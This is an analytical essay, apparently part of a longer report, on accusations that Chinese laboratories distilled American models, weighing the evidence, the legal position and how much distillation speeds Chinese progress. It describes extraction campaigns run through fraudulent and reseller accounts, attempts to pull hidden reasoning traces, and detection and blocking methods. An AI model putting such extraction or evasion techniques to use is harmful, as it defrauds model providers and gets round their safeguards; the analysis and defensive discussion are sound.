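Training on another model's text has practical advantages, though. It works between any two models, whereas comparing their probabilities directly requires both to split text into the same tokens. Text can also be stored, edited, translated and sold.

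### What the student has to know already

Training on text works well when the student model already has most of the necessary knowledge and needs to learn how to use it. The student can learn to break a problem into steps, check a result, call a software tool or recover from an error. It can also learn facts that appear in the answers, but not the much larger body of knowledge that the questions didn't cover.

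DeepSeek's R1 paper shows that the results of training on another model's answers depend heavily on the model being trained. DeepSeek trained several smaller open models on the same 800,000 examples, most of them from R1. The larger models, which had more ability to build on, did better on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest. The Qwen version with 1.5 billion weights solved 29% of the problems, the 7-billion version 56%, and the 32-billion version 73%.

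A weak student model may learn the teacher's style without its ability. If an answer relies on a theorem the student has never properly learned, training still rewards the student for writing the theorem's name at the right point. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers impressed human raters but remained much weaker than ChatGPT on tasks their training examples did not cover. Starting from a better base model helped more than training on more of ChatGPT's answers.

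Answers also don't contain the teacher's weights, the design of its network or the software that trained it. Microsoft AI (2026) also cautions, in the technical report on its MAI-Thinking-1 model, that ability imitated through distillation is quicker to acquire but harder to steer. Microsoft presents this as a principle behind its own product, so it is not an independent finding.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own experiments, a student could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contained little about either subject, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything. The student did not acquire the teacher's safeguards. The gain in abilities is consistent with the limits above if the student had already learned the relevant biology or programming in pre-training, but Anthropic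 gives no figures for the size of the effect.

### The first accusation and DeepSeek's reply

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people they linked to DeepSeek drawing large amounts of data from OpenAI's service the previous autumn. OpenAI did not publish the records or the number of queries.

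In September 2025, *Nature* published the R1 paper with the reviewers' questions and DeepSeek's replies. DeepSeek said that R1 had not learned to reason by copying examples from OpenAI's models. It said the base model had learned from ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so it might have absorbed some of those models' knowledge indirectly. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer from Hugging Face, told *Nature* he could not be completely certain that R1 had not been trained on OpenAI's examples, but that other teams' replications suggested the method worked without them.

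This is a credible answer about R1's reasoning, because its forerunner, R1-Zero, had improved without worked examples from anyone. But that doesn't prove that DeepSeek never used copied answers, and nobody outside the company could inspect the training data.

### The accusations of early 2026

OpenAI raised the subject again in a memo to American lawmakers on 12 February 2026. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using disguised methods to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. Just Security quotes OpenAI's statement to a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that Google also complained about a campaign that had sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests, and that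 it blamed companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge.

Anthropic gave much more detail on 23 February. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and over 3.4 million to Moonshot. It attributed just over 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the laboratory people accuse most often.

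Anthropic linked accounts to laboratories through internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests, and, in some cases, information from other companies. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It also watched MiniMax's campaign as it happened. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Any customer might switch to a better model that quickly, so the switch alone is weak evidence of an organised effort to train a model. Anthropic also reports that the traffic matched MiniMax's public product plans, which is better evidence.

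Account records of this kind can show who asked what and how often, but not what happened to the answers afterwards. Only Anthropic has the records, so nobody else can check the counts or look for innocent accounts that its methods might have flagged.

In April, the White House made the same accusation in a memo by Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser. The memo, quoted by ASIS International, describes coordinated campaigns through tens of thousands of accounts. In June, Anthropic wrote to two senators accusing Alibaba of using fake accounts to extract Claude's responses. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* gives a total of 28.8 million exchanges, and eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates them from 22 April to 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, or 26 per account each day, which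 would be hard to notice without linking the accounts.

### Anthropic's September report

By September, Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) names Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax, and gives totals for four.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
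|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | June to July |

These four add up to about 190 million. The Alibaba figure and the one in the June letter both include May and early June, so they cannot be added together.

The number of exchanges, each consisting of one request and one reply, is a rough measure of how much a student model could learn. An agent may need dozens of exchanges to repair one program, and a developer may filter out much of what it collects. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges could therefore have produced far fewer training examples. Anthropic says that Alibaba converted transcripts of Claude's reasoning into worked examples for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and also used Claude to help build training infrastructure and practice environments.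 Help with infrastructure and environments could speed up a laboratory's work even if the student model never trained on Claude's answers.

Other requests sent to Claude came from the laboratories' own customers. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days and showed users Claude's replies as if they came from Kimi, according to Infobae. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed their users' conversations into Claude and trained on the results. Some of those conversations contained names, email addresses and company data. Customers' requests make good training questions because they show what people want a model to do.

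The laboratories reach Claude mostly through resellers who hide the buyer's identity behind many false accounts. One reseller may serve several laboratories and unrelated customers at once, which complicates attribution. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic reports high confidence in its attributions, but a reader can't tell how it divided the traffic on shared accounts.

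Resellers can also make the counts too low, because some save conversations and sell the transcripts to laboratories, which then get Claude's answers without sending requests themselves. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this trade harder to stop than direct querying.

### The government's advisory

On 8 September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and the Shanghai laboratory StepFun had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies'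 development strategy.

The advisory broadens the private accusations because the agencies could combine information about several American companies. But it leaves out the evidence for its conclusions about each laboratory, and some of its details are inconsistent.

It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of them, including Claude 3.7 and Grok 4, came out after R1's release on 20 January 2025. Three, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August or September 2025. DeepSeek updated both V3 and R1 during 2025, so models released after R1 could have contributed to later versions, but not to the original R1, which made DeepSeek famous.

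The NSA, CISA and the FBI say Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But only one of the distillation cases in Anthropic's September report involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, and that may be the abandoned attempt on Fable by Z.ai that Infobae describes. The agencies may have known of access that Anthropic missed or left out. Their list of models Moonshot used also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released under a licence that lets anyone use it for training, so the list mixes permitted and forbidden sources.

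The central charge may still be true, but these problems make the advisory weak evidence about which American model contributed to which Chinese one, and even weaker evidence that distillation is the core of Chinese development. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

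### OpenAI's account of Moonshot

OpenAI made its own detailed accusation on 30 September. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* summarises the company's post about attempts to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. The attempts began at low volume on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users. OpenAI said it had stopped the campaign by 28 July. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI* reports that OpenAI later found more than 15,000 users who had sent similar prompts.

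OpenAI believes people associated with Moonshot formed the core of the group, but it is not sure everyone was working together. It did not disclose how many users had links to Moonshot, which models they targeted or how often they succeeded. The peak amounts to about four requests per user, a tiny volume compared with the millions of exchanges that Anthropic counted. Even a few reasoning traces can be useful, for example to learn how a leading model approaches difficult problems. The campaign may also have been a trial for a larger one.

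Most of the material probably came too late for Moonshot to train Kimi K3 on it, although Business Today raises that possibility. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, eight days before the activity peaked. Only the low-volume activity of early July could have come in time, and by then the model must have been almost finished. Later Kimi models could have benefited from all of the material.

### What Chinese documents show

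In November, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. According to The Straits Times, these describe researchers who use American models to answer questions and write code, companies that sell software to automate the process, and specialist workers who prepare the results for training.

Researchers at leading developers helped write some of these papers. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described a project in which GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote non-Chinese training examples. The researchers improved and graded these examples, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan trained a small model to coordinate several AI agents, using plans generated by GPT-4o.

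These papers are the strongest evidence that Chinese researchers have trained models on the answers of American models, because the researchers report it themselves. However, the papers mostly cover small or experimental models, and they do not show what Moonshot used to train K3 or what DeepSeek used to train V4. They also suggest that many Chinese researchers saw nothing to hide, at least when writing about models that did not compete with the American model that supplied the answers.

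### Denials

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusation when TechInformed reported it. Tom's Hardware notes that Moonshot later denied that Kimi K3 was a product of distillation. This denial doesn't rule out narrower claims, since a company can truthfully say that it built its own model and still have used some of Claude's answers in post-training. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declined to confirm that K3 was distilled, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*.

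The Chinese government mainly defends distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that on 9 September the Ministry of Commerce called it a neutral and widely used method and said the American accusations had no basis in fact or law. China has also threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its models. However, an unnamed American official told Reuters that Chinese officials had said in private, at a July meeting in Chengdu, that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, though they made no concrete commitments.

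Chinese critics also point to the accusers' motives. A memo from Fudan University notes that Anthropic presented the dispute as a matter of national security and used the same announcement to defend American chip controls. Anthropic did argue that Chinese progress depends significantly on American models and that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. It has an interest in publicising every campaign it finds, but it would take a considerable risk by inventing detailed records and giving them to the government and other laboratories.

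### An unsettled legal position

No law forbids distillation as such. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI restricts using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids using its models to train competitors without permission. A laboratory that ignores these terms may breach a contract, but an American company would have difficulty enforcing a judgment in China and might struggle to prove it had a contract with a laboratory that got access through a reseller.

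Copyright gives American AI companies little protection. American law protects works by human authors, so a model's unedited answers probably aren't copyrighted, and OpenAI's terms give the user whatever rights exist in the output. Trade-secret law, which permits reverse engineering but not obtaining secrets by misrepresentation, may apply in some cases. Answers that any customer can read are hardly secret, but reasoning traces that the company deliberately hides are more likely to qualify. Using stolen cards or credentials is illegal regardless of how the answers are used.

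The US government also lacks an obvious tool against unauthorised distillation. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, reported in June that export controls did not cover it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that covert, large-scale distillation could lead to sanctions or a place on the Entity List, which restricts a foreign company's access to American goods. He was referring to cases that "cross the line into IP theft", but he did not say where that line is. Chinese developers are also unsure. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that the developers had asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins.

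American developers are in an awkward position when they call unauthorised learning theft, as The Decoder noted in its report on the February complaints. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023 for training on its articles without permission. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

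That ruling suggests a useful distinction for distillation between how a company gets a model's answers and whether it may train on them. The objection to fraudulent accounts and stolen credentials is strong even if one thinks models should be free to learn from one another, but a company that has trained on other people's writing without asking will find it harder to object to the training itself. Fortune (2026) likewise asked where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

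### Why resemblance is not proof

People often cite a Chinese model calling itself Claude or ChatGPT as evidence that it was trained on that model's answers, but this is weak evidence. DeepSeek-V3 did this soon after its release in December 2024. A year earlier, Google's Gemini had told users who asked in Chinese that it was Wenxin, a model from China's Baidu, and few people concluded that Google had distilled Baidu's model. The internet contains many chatbot conversations, and a model trained on enough of them may misidentify itself.

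When a model calls itself Claude, that is some evidence that it was trained on Claude's answers, but weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of models trained on Claude's answers sometimes call themselves Claude, and that 10% of other models do too. Someone who put the probability of such training at 50% before seeing the slip should then raise it to 75% (0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1)). The absence of a slip is even weaker evidence that a model wasn't trained this way, because a developer can easily delete Claude's name from the training examples.

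If Anthropic's account of Moonshot's relayed requests is correct, some people who thought they were testing Kimi in the summer of 2026 were reading replies from Claude. The name "Claude" in such a reply would be evidence of how Moonshot's servers handled the request, not of how Kimi was trained.

Similar style or reasoning can also have several causes. Two models may have been trained on the same web pages or with the same published recipe, or may simply have reached the same correct solution. A laboratory may also have bought training examples from a supplier whose workers secretly used an American chatbot, in which case it trained on American answers without setting out to copy them. Comparing the finished models' texts cannot distinguish between these causes.

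The teacher model's owner can do better by planting a marker. It could give suspicious accounts answers with a rare but harmless pattern of word choice, then look for that pattern in models released later. The pattern must be rare enough that no model would pick it up by accident and strong enough to survive filtering and rewriting. It must also stay out of public text, or other models will learn it from the web.

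A second test uses answers the owner already has. It takes the replies that a suspected laboratory collected, and comparable replies that the teacher gave to other customers. It then calculates

D = mean of ln p_S(collected replies) − mean of ln p_S(other replies),

where p_S is the probability that the suspected student assigns to each reply, adjusted for length. A general similarity to Claude should raise both averages equally. If the student has trained on the collected replies, it should find them unusually predictable, and D should be clearly above zero. The two sets of questions must be closely matched, or D might only show that the laboratory had asked easier ones. Later training can also blur the memory, and the test would miss a laboratory that used Claude only to grade its student's work.

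Anthropic could run this test on Kimi K3, because the weights are public and it has its own records of the exchanges. Running it on Alibaba's closed "Max" models would require Alibaba to disclose the probabilities.

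## How much Chinese progress depends on distillation

The amount of text a Chinese laboratory collected from American models is a useful starting point for estimating how much it gained from them, because the amount limits which stages of training the text could have influenced. Proof that the laboratory collected the text is not enough to establish the size of the gain.

### How much text the laboratories collected

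Anthropic counts exchanges, so any estimate of the amount of text depends on the average length of an exchange. A short question and answer might take up 2,000 tokens. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published by Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, who helped develop the open model Olmo 3, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which is more realistic for agent work. The rows below roughly match the totals Anthropic announced in February and September 2026.

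| Exchanges | At 2,000 tokens each | At 10,000 | At 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 32 billion | 160 billion | 400 billion |
| 200 million | 400 billion | 2 trillion | 5 trillion |

A frontier model's pre-training set contains roughly 15 to 30 trillion tokens. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, the September total equals 1–3% of such a set and the February total at most 0.2%. Post-training sets are far smaller. Olmo 3's worked examples came to 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks ten times as many would be reasonable. Even the smallest figure in the table is larger than Olmo 3's set of worked examples.

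The figure of five trillion tokens is almost certainly too high, though that many would also be a substantial addition to pre-training. Each request in an agent's session usually repeats the conversation so far, so adding up the exchanges counts the same text many times. The total also covers several laboratories, whose shares were very unequal. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's share of the September figures comes to about 300 billion tokens, Moonshot's to 46 billion, DeepSeek's to 24 billion and Z.ai's to 7 billion.

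Distillation could therefore matter most at the beginning of post-training, where a small set of examples can have a large effect. During reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a question if every attempt fails. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 tries, and the developer samples 64 attempts per question. Only 6% of the questions will produce at least one success (1 − 0.999⁶⁴). If training on a stronger model's answers first raises the success rate to 5%, that share rises to 96%, and the developer gets about fifteen times as many useful questions from the same chips.

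From then on, the model learns mainly from its own attempts. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) says that mixing in another model's answers at this point does harm, because they don't reflect what the student model would have tried. Generating these attempts uses most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and copied answers can't replace them.

A stronger model could still grade the attempts. The technology analyst Ben Thompson has argued that distillation now happens during reinforcement learning and is therefore becoming more important. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, replies that the strongest models are too expensive for this, that grading by models is messy, and that the use Anthropic had reported involved very few samples. The last point was right about DeepSeek in February, since its 150,000 exchanges could grade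 64 attempts at each of only 2,300 questions. But the 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek over two weeks in July would cover about 189,000 questions at that rate. Nobody has published how many of these were for grading, but the volume no longer rules out Thompson's view.

### ByteDance's ban

If Chinese labs needed the outputs of American models to keep up, a lab that refused to use them should fall behind its Chinese rivals. ByteDance is the closest example of such a lab. Pekingnology's *ByteDance's Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* summarises a Chinese account based on anonymous insiders. According to this account, ByteDance began checking its engineers' use of OpenAI's service in April 2023 and then barred all GPT-generated text from its training data. The company reportedly later compared samples of its models' output with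 GPT's, partly to catch data workers who had secretly used GPT.

ByteDance lets Seed, its AI laboratory, distil the company's own models but not competitors'. Seed researchers have asked for an exception at least three times since 2025. The first request followed DeepSeek's R1. The next came around the turn of 2026, when American laboratories were installing Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies could not buy. Supporters argued that competing models' answers would show Seed which approaches worked and save it from spending scarce compute on the others. After Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, some researchers suggested distilling only open-weight models, which ByteDance could run on its own servers without false accounts. The founder, Zhang Yiming, refused that too. He told staff that AI development required "long-termism and delayed gratification", according to The Standard's *ByteDance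 founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation, The Paper reports*.

ByteDance's ban on distillation does seem to have set it back. Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026) reports that smaller Chinese laboratories have surpassed its best models. Stan points out in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (2026) that Anthropic has accused several of those laboratories of distillation, but not ByteDance. A shortage of compute can't explain why Moonshot overtook ByteDance, which has more money, more staff and probably far more chips. The size of ByteDance's disadvantage is unclear, because its flagship language models have appeared on few international leaderboards.

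But other large companies with plenty of compute, including Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, also ranked behind K3 in July. A big company can trail a small one because of its priorities or management. ByteDance, for example, has put great effort into video, and its Seedance 2.0 video model is highly regarded.

ByteDance is also an imperfect example of a company that abstains from distillation. Some of its engineers used GPT-generated data in research on a small model in 2023. A press report from that December, reposted by Techyes (2023), said the company had misused OpenAI's service, months after the reported ban. The explicit rule against learning from open-weight models such as K3 dates only from the summer of 2026. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that distillation helps, and it can't be used to estimate how much. The internal debates are more informative. Researchers who knew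 Seed's problems firsthand expected answers from American models to bring a quick improvement, but even they wanted those answers as a supplement to Seed's own pre-training.

### Kimi K3's weakness in hacking

Distillation might also show in what a model can and can't do. American companies block many requests about hacking, so a model trained on their models' answers could be strong in most subjects but weak at hacking.

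The results of a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI in July fit this description. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 security flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model tries to build a working attack in stages, from crashing the program to reading and changing its memory and finally running code of the attacker's choice. The institutes also tested K3 on "The Last Ones", the simulated company network with 32 steps. They switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

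| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks in which the model ran its own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The gap in the second row is too large to be due to chance. K3 failed all 41 tasks. A model with a 7% chance of success on each task would do that about one time in twenty, so K3's true rate is probably below 7%, compared with nearly 50% for the American models. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it six and seven times. The institutes call their results preliminary. They ran only selected tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, and K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone.

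Neither institute connected the results with distillation, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* does. It suggests that Moonshot trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent work. Claude's filters would have kept advanced attacks out of those answers. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes one such filter, which passes Fable 5 requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A laboratory that asked Fable 5 about hacking might therefore collect only the weaker model's answers.

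This is plausible, but other models have similar weaknesses that filters can't explain. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was more than 30 points behind GPT-5.5 on abstract puzzles and on rewriting programs, and American companies don't block either kind of task. Chinese models may simply do worse on long, difficult tasks of any kind. Moonshot may also have paid little attention to hacking, which was absent from the 35 benchmarks it reported for K3.

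Z.ai's models are harder to reconcile with the distillation explanation. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025 in overall ability and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 in cyber. It therefore lagged by about six months overall but only four in cyber, where answers from American models are hardest to get.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months later. Z.ai writes in *GLM-5.3* that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training. Its ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, and Z.ai credits more reinforcement learning in longer and more varied programming environments. The new score is well above K3's but below the 78% that Z.ai reports for Anthropic's Mythos 5. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model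 carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%.

Anthropic disputes Z.ai's account, saying that Z.ai extracted cyber abilities from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. If so, the filters did not prevent Z.ai from extracting those abilities, and they explain less of K3's weakness. If Z.ai's account is right, a laboratory can more than double its ExploitBench score through its own post-training, and K3's low score may only mean that Moonshot had not tried to raise it. K3's cyber results are poor evidence of distillation under either account.

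### After Anthropic tightened access

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced that new safeguards had cut the data distillers were collecting from Claude by about 90% to 99%. The safeguards mainly protect Claude's reasoning traces. Anthropic now limits the movement of reasoning data between accounts and uses a two-stage classifier, a separate model, to detect attempts to extract the reasoning. It also bans persistent offenders, caps their use, or charges them for blocked requests. The company puts the classifier's false-alarm rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, and says it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and the revenue from them.

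Only Anthropic can check this figure, and it can count only the extraction it detects. Laboratories that learned to hide their requests better could produce the same measured decline. Even a real 90% cut could leave a useful amount. If laboratories had been collecting 400 billion tokens, a 90% cut would leave them 40 billion, twice the size of Olmo 3's set of examples, and a 99% cut would leave 4 billion.

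Laboratories can also switch to a different teacher model. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) relays The Information's report that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic's change. Unnamed sources told The Information that the laboratories relied heavily on Astra's answers for Kimi K3.1 Pro and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. No published records confirm this. Since K3.1 Pro came out only 11 days after Anthropic's announcement, its short lag is weak evidence of how Moonshot will fare without Claude.

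The first reports that safeguards against distillation were slowing Chinese labs came in late November, from a Reuters investigation in The Business Times. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and one person familiar with the matter said better safeguards were part of the reason. Another insider said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because data from Anthropic and OpenAI had become hard to get. A different person, who knows Moonshot's operations, expected Kimi K4 around mid-2027. Moonshot has released a major model every six months (K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026), so K4 would normally have been due in January 2027.

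These statements are valuable because they come from people close to the laboratories rather than from American accusers. They also contradict Moonshot, which told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Two people confirmed that GLM-5.5 was late, but each claim that safeguards slowed a laboratory rests on one anonymous person, who may not know all the reasons for the delay or may prefer to blame outsiders.

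The November rule on rented compute makes the effect of the safeguards even harder to isolate. It took effect only days before the Reuters report, so it can't explain all the trouble with GLM-5.5, but companies may have reacted in advance. The Information reported that Moonshot had already dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The forecasts depend mostly on compute. The forecast of a year-long gap between Moonshot's releases assumes the company loses all its overseas capacity, and the rule could delay Z.ai's launch to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

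GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion weights, four times as many as GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released in the meantime. If both models use the same share of their weights for each token, GLM-5.5 needs four times as much compute to train on the same text, and a run of that size can also be late for ordinary engineering reasons. A slip from November to early 2027 would be a delay of two to four months. If the source is right, the loss of answers from American models caused only part of that delay. Z.ai had also collected the least from Claude of the four laboratories in Anthropic's September totals.

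### Experiments with and without a teacher

A controlled experiment avoids these complications by training the same base model twice, once with a stronger model's answers and once without. DeepSeek's R1 paper reports such an experiment on Alibaba's Qwen model with 32 billion weights. DeepSeek trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no worked examples, and that copy solved 47% of the problems in the AIME 2024 mathematics contest. The copy trained on R1's answers, without reinforcement learning, solved 73%.

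For a small model, good answers from a teacher can help more than a long and expensive training run. Larger models depend less on a teacher. The much larger R1-Zero passed 70% on the same contest using only its own attempts. Beren takes this as proof that a laboratory can start without anyone else's reasoning traces, although he admits the result was less efficient and slightly odd. Microsoft also claims to have built its recent reasoning model without a teacher's traces, but Beren is moderately sceptical because such traces are now all over the internet and hard to remove from a training set.

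A stronger model is not always a better teacher. The open research project OpenThoughts found that QwQ-32B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, which has about twenty times as many weights and scored higher on the tests. According to Lambert, OpenThoughts and the Olmo team have both found it very hard to get any benefit from using the strongest models as teachers, and some teachers unexpectedly make a student worse. A laboratory that loses access to the best American model may therefore lose less than the difference in ability between that model and its replacement suggests.

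These experiments leave out the comparison that matters most for Chinese flagships. To make it, a developer would train one copy of a frontier-sized base model on answers from American models and another on the same number of answers from paid experts or the developer's own earlier models, then put both through the same long reinforcement learning. If the second copy caught up during reinforcement learning, distillation would save time but add no lasting ability. No laboratory has published such an experiment, which would cost nearly as much as building two flagship models.

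### The case that distillation is central

Anthropic argues that Chinese advances depend in significant part on abilities extracted from American models, and American security agencies go further and call distillation the core of Chinese development. The best argument for their view starts from China's shortage of compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* finds no reason to expect laboratories with few chips to discover better methods much faster than those with many, and notes that the modern language model and the reasoning model came from Google and OpenAI. Yet Chinese laboratories stay only months behind. Based on compute alone, a laboratory with a sixth of the leader's compute should lag by 8 to 11 months, but the measured lag is 4 to 8 months, so something else may be shortening it by three or four months.

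According to Just Security, the Brookings Institution has suggested that large-scale distillation could partly explain Chinese progress. An American model's answers reflect expensive experiments and training, but a Chinese laboratory can get each one for the price of a query. Interconnects doubts that distillation is crucial but describes it as a shortcut to more compute that is far easier to arrange than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. Each new American model also gives Chinese laboratories new answers to train on, which may be why MiniMax redirected its requests within a day of a Claude release.

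The laboratories' behaviour gives this argument some support, because they probably wouldn't maintain tens of thousands of false accounts to get answers they didn't value. But heavy use shows only that American answers are cheaper or better than the alternatives. A company may collect 100 million exchanges because they cost less than hiring experts, and still manage reasonably well after losing access.

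### The case that it is overrated

Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, thinks cutting off American answers would not slow Chinese laboratories much. In his view, getting a model to its first few successes rarely holds reinforcement learning back. The harder problems are building varied practice environments that the model can't cheat, making the checkers reliable, and keeping a large training system stable. A laboratory has to develop these skills itself. Lambert agrees that much work remains after the first worked examples, and expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning contributes more of the final performance. He also thinks Fable 5 came too late to have much effect on K3 or GLM-5.2.

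Chinese laboratories have alternatives to training on American models' answers. Western laboratories pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have experts solve problems and write down their reasoning, which Beren calls distilling from humans. China has plenty of experts who could do the same. A laboratory can also have its own model attempt each problem many times, then train it on the successful attempts. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* therefore predicts that losing access to American models would be only a temporary setback, and would hurt independent laboratories more than the big technology companies.

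Charles O'Neill, a head of model training at the American company Baseten, thinks people exaggerate how much of Chinese models' ability comes from Anthropic's models, according to The Indian Express. Some of the sceptics, like the accusers, have an interest in the question. Baseten sells access to Chinese models, and Beren says Zyphra itself distils because distilling is much cheaper than paying people.

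Beren himself describes human data as slow and expensive, which weakens this argument. If a laboratory trying to keep up takes six months to organise a substitute, it still loses much of that time. Chinese laboratories also use American models for more than worked examples. If Anthropic is right that Alibaba had Claude help build practice environments, access to Claude eased one of the bottlenecks that Beren says laboratories must overcome themselves.

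Distillation probably speeds up Chinese post-training but is not its main basis. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories gain about seven months from all the ways of following American work, which can serve as a rough upper limit for distillation alone. A gain of one to three months for the laboratories that distil most would fit the reported delays and the experiments, but this is a judgement, and no one has measured it. If access to American models were cut off, the loss would probably be largest in the first year and shrink as laboratories found other models to distil.

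### What would separate the two views by mid-2027

Late releases of GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 would be weak evidence that Chinese progress depends on distillation, since the compute rule could cause the same delays. The total lag behind American models would be better evidence if it grew by more than the rule can explain. Losing all rented computing capacity should add two to three months to the lag. If Chinese models released in spring 2027 were a year behind on a stable index, up from about six months, losing access to American models' answers would be a serious possible explanation for the rest of the increase. If the lag stayed below eight months while all the major American companies kept strict defences against distillation, that would count against the view that distillation is central.

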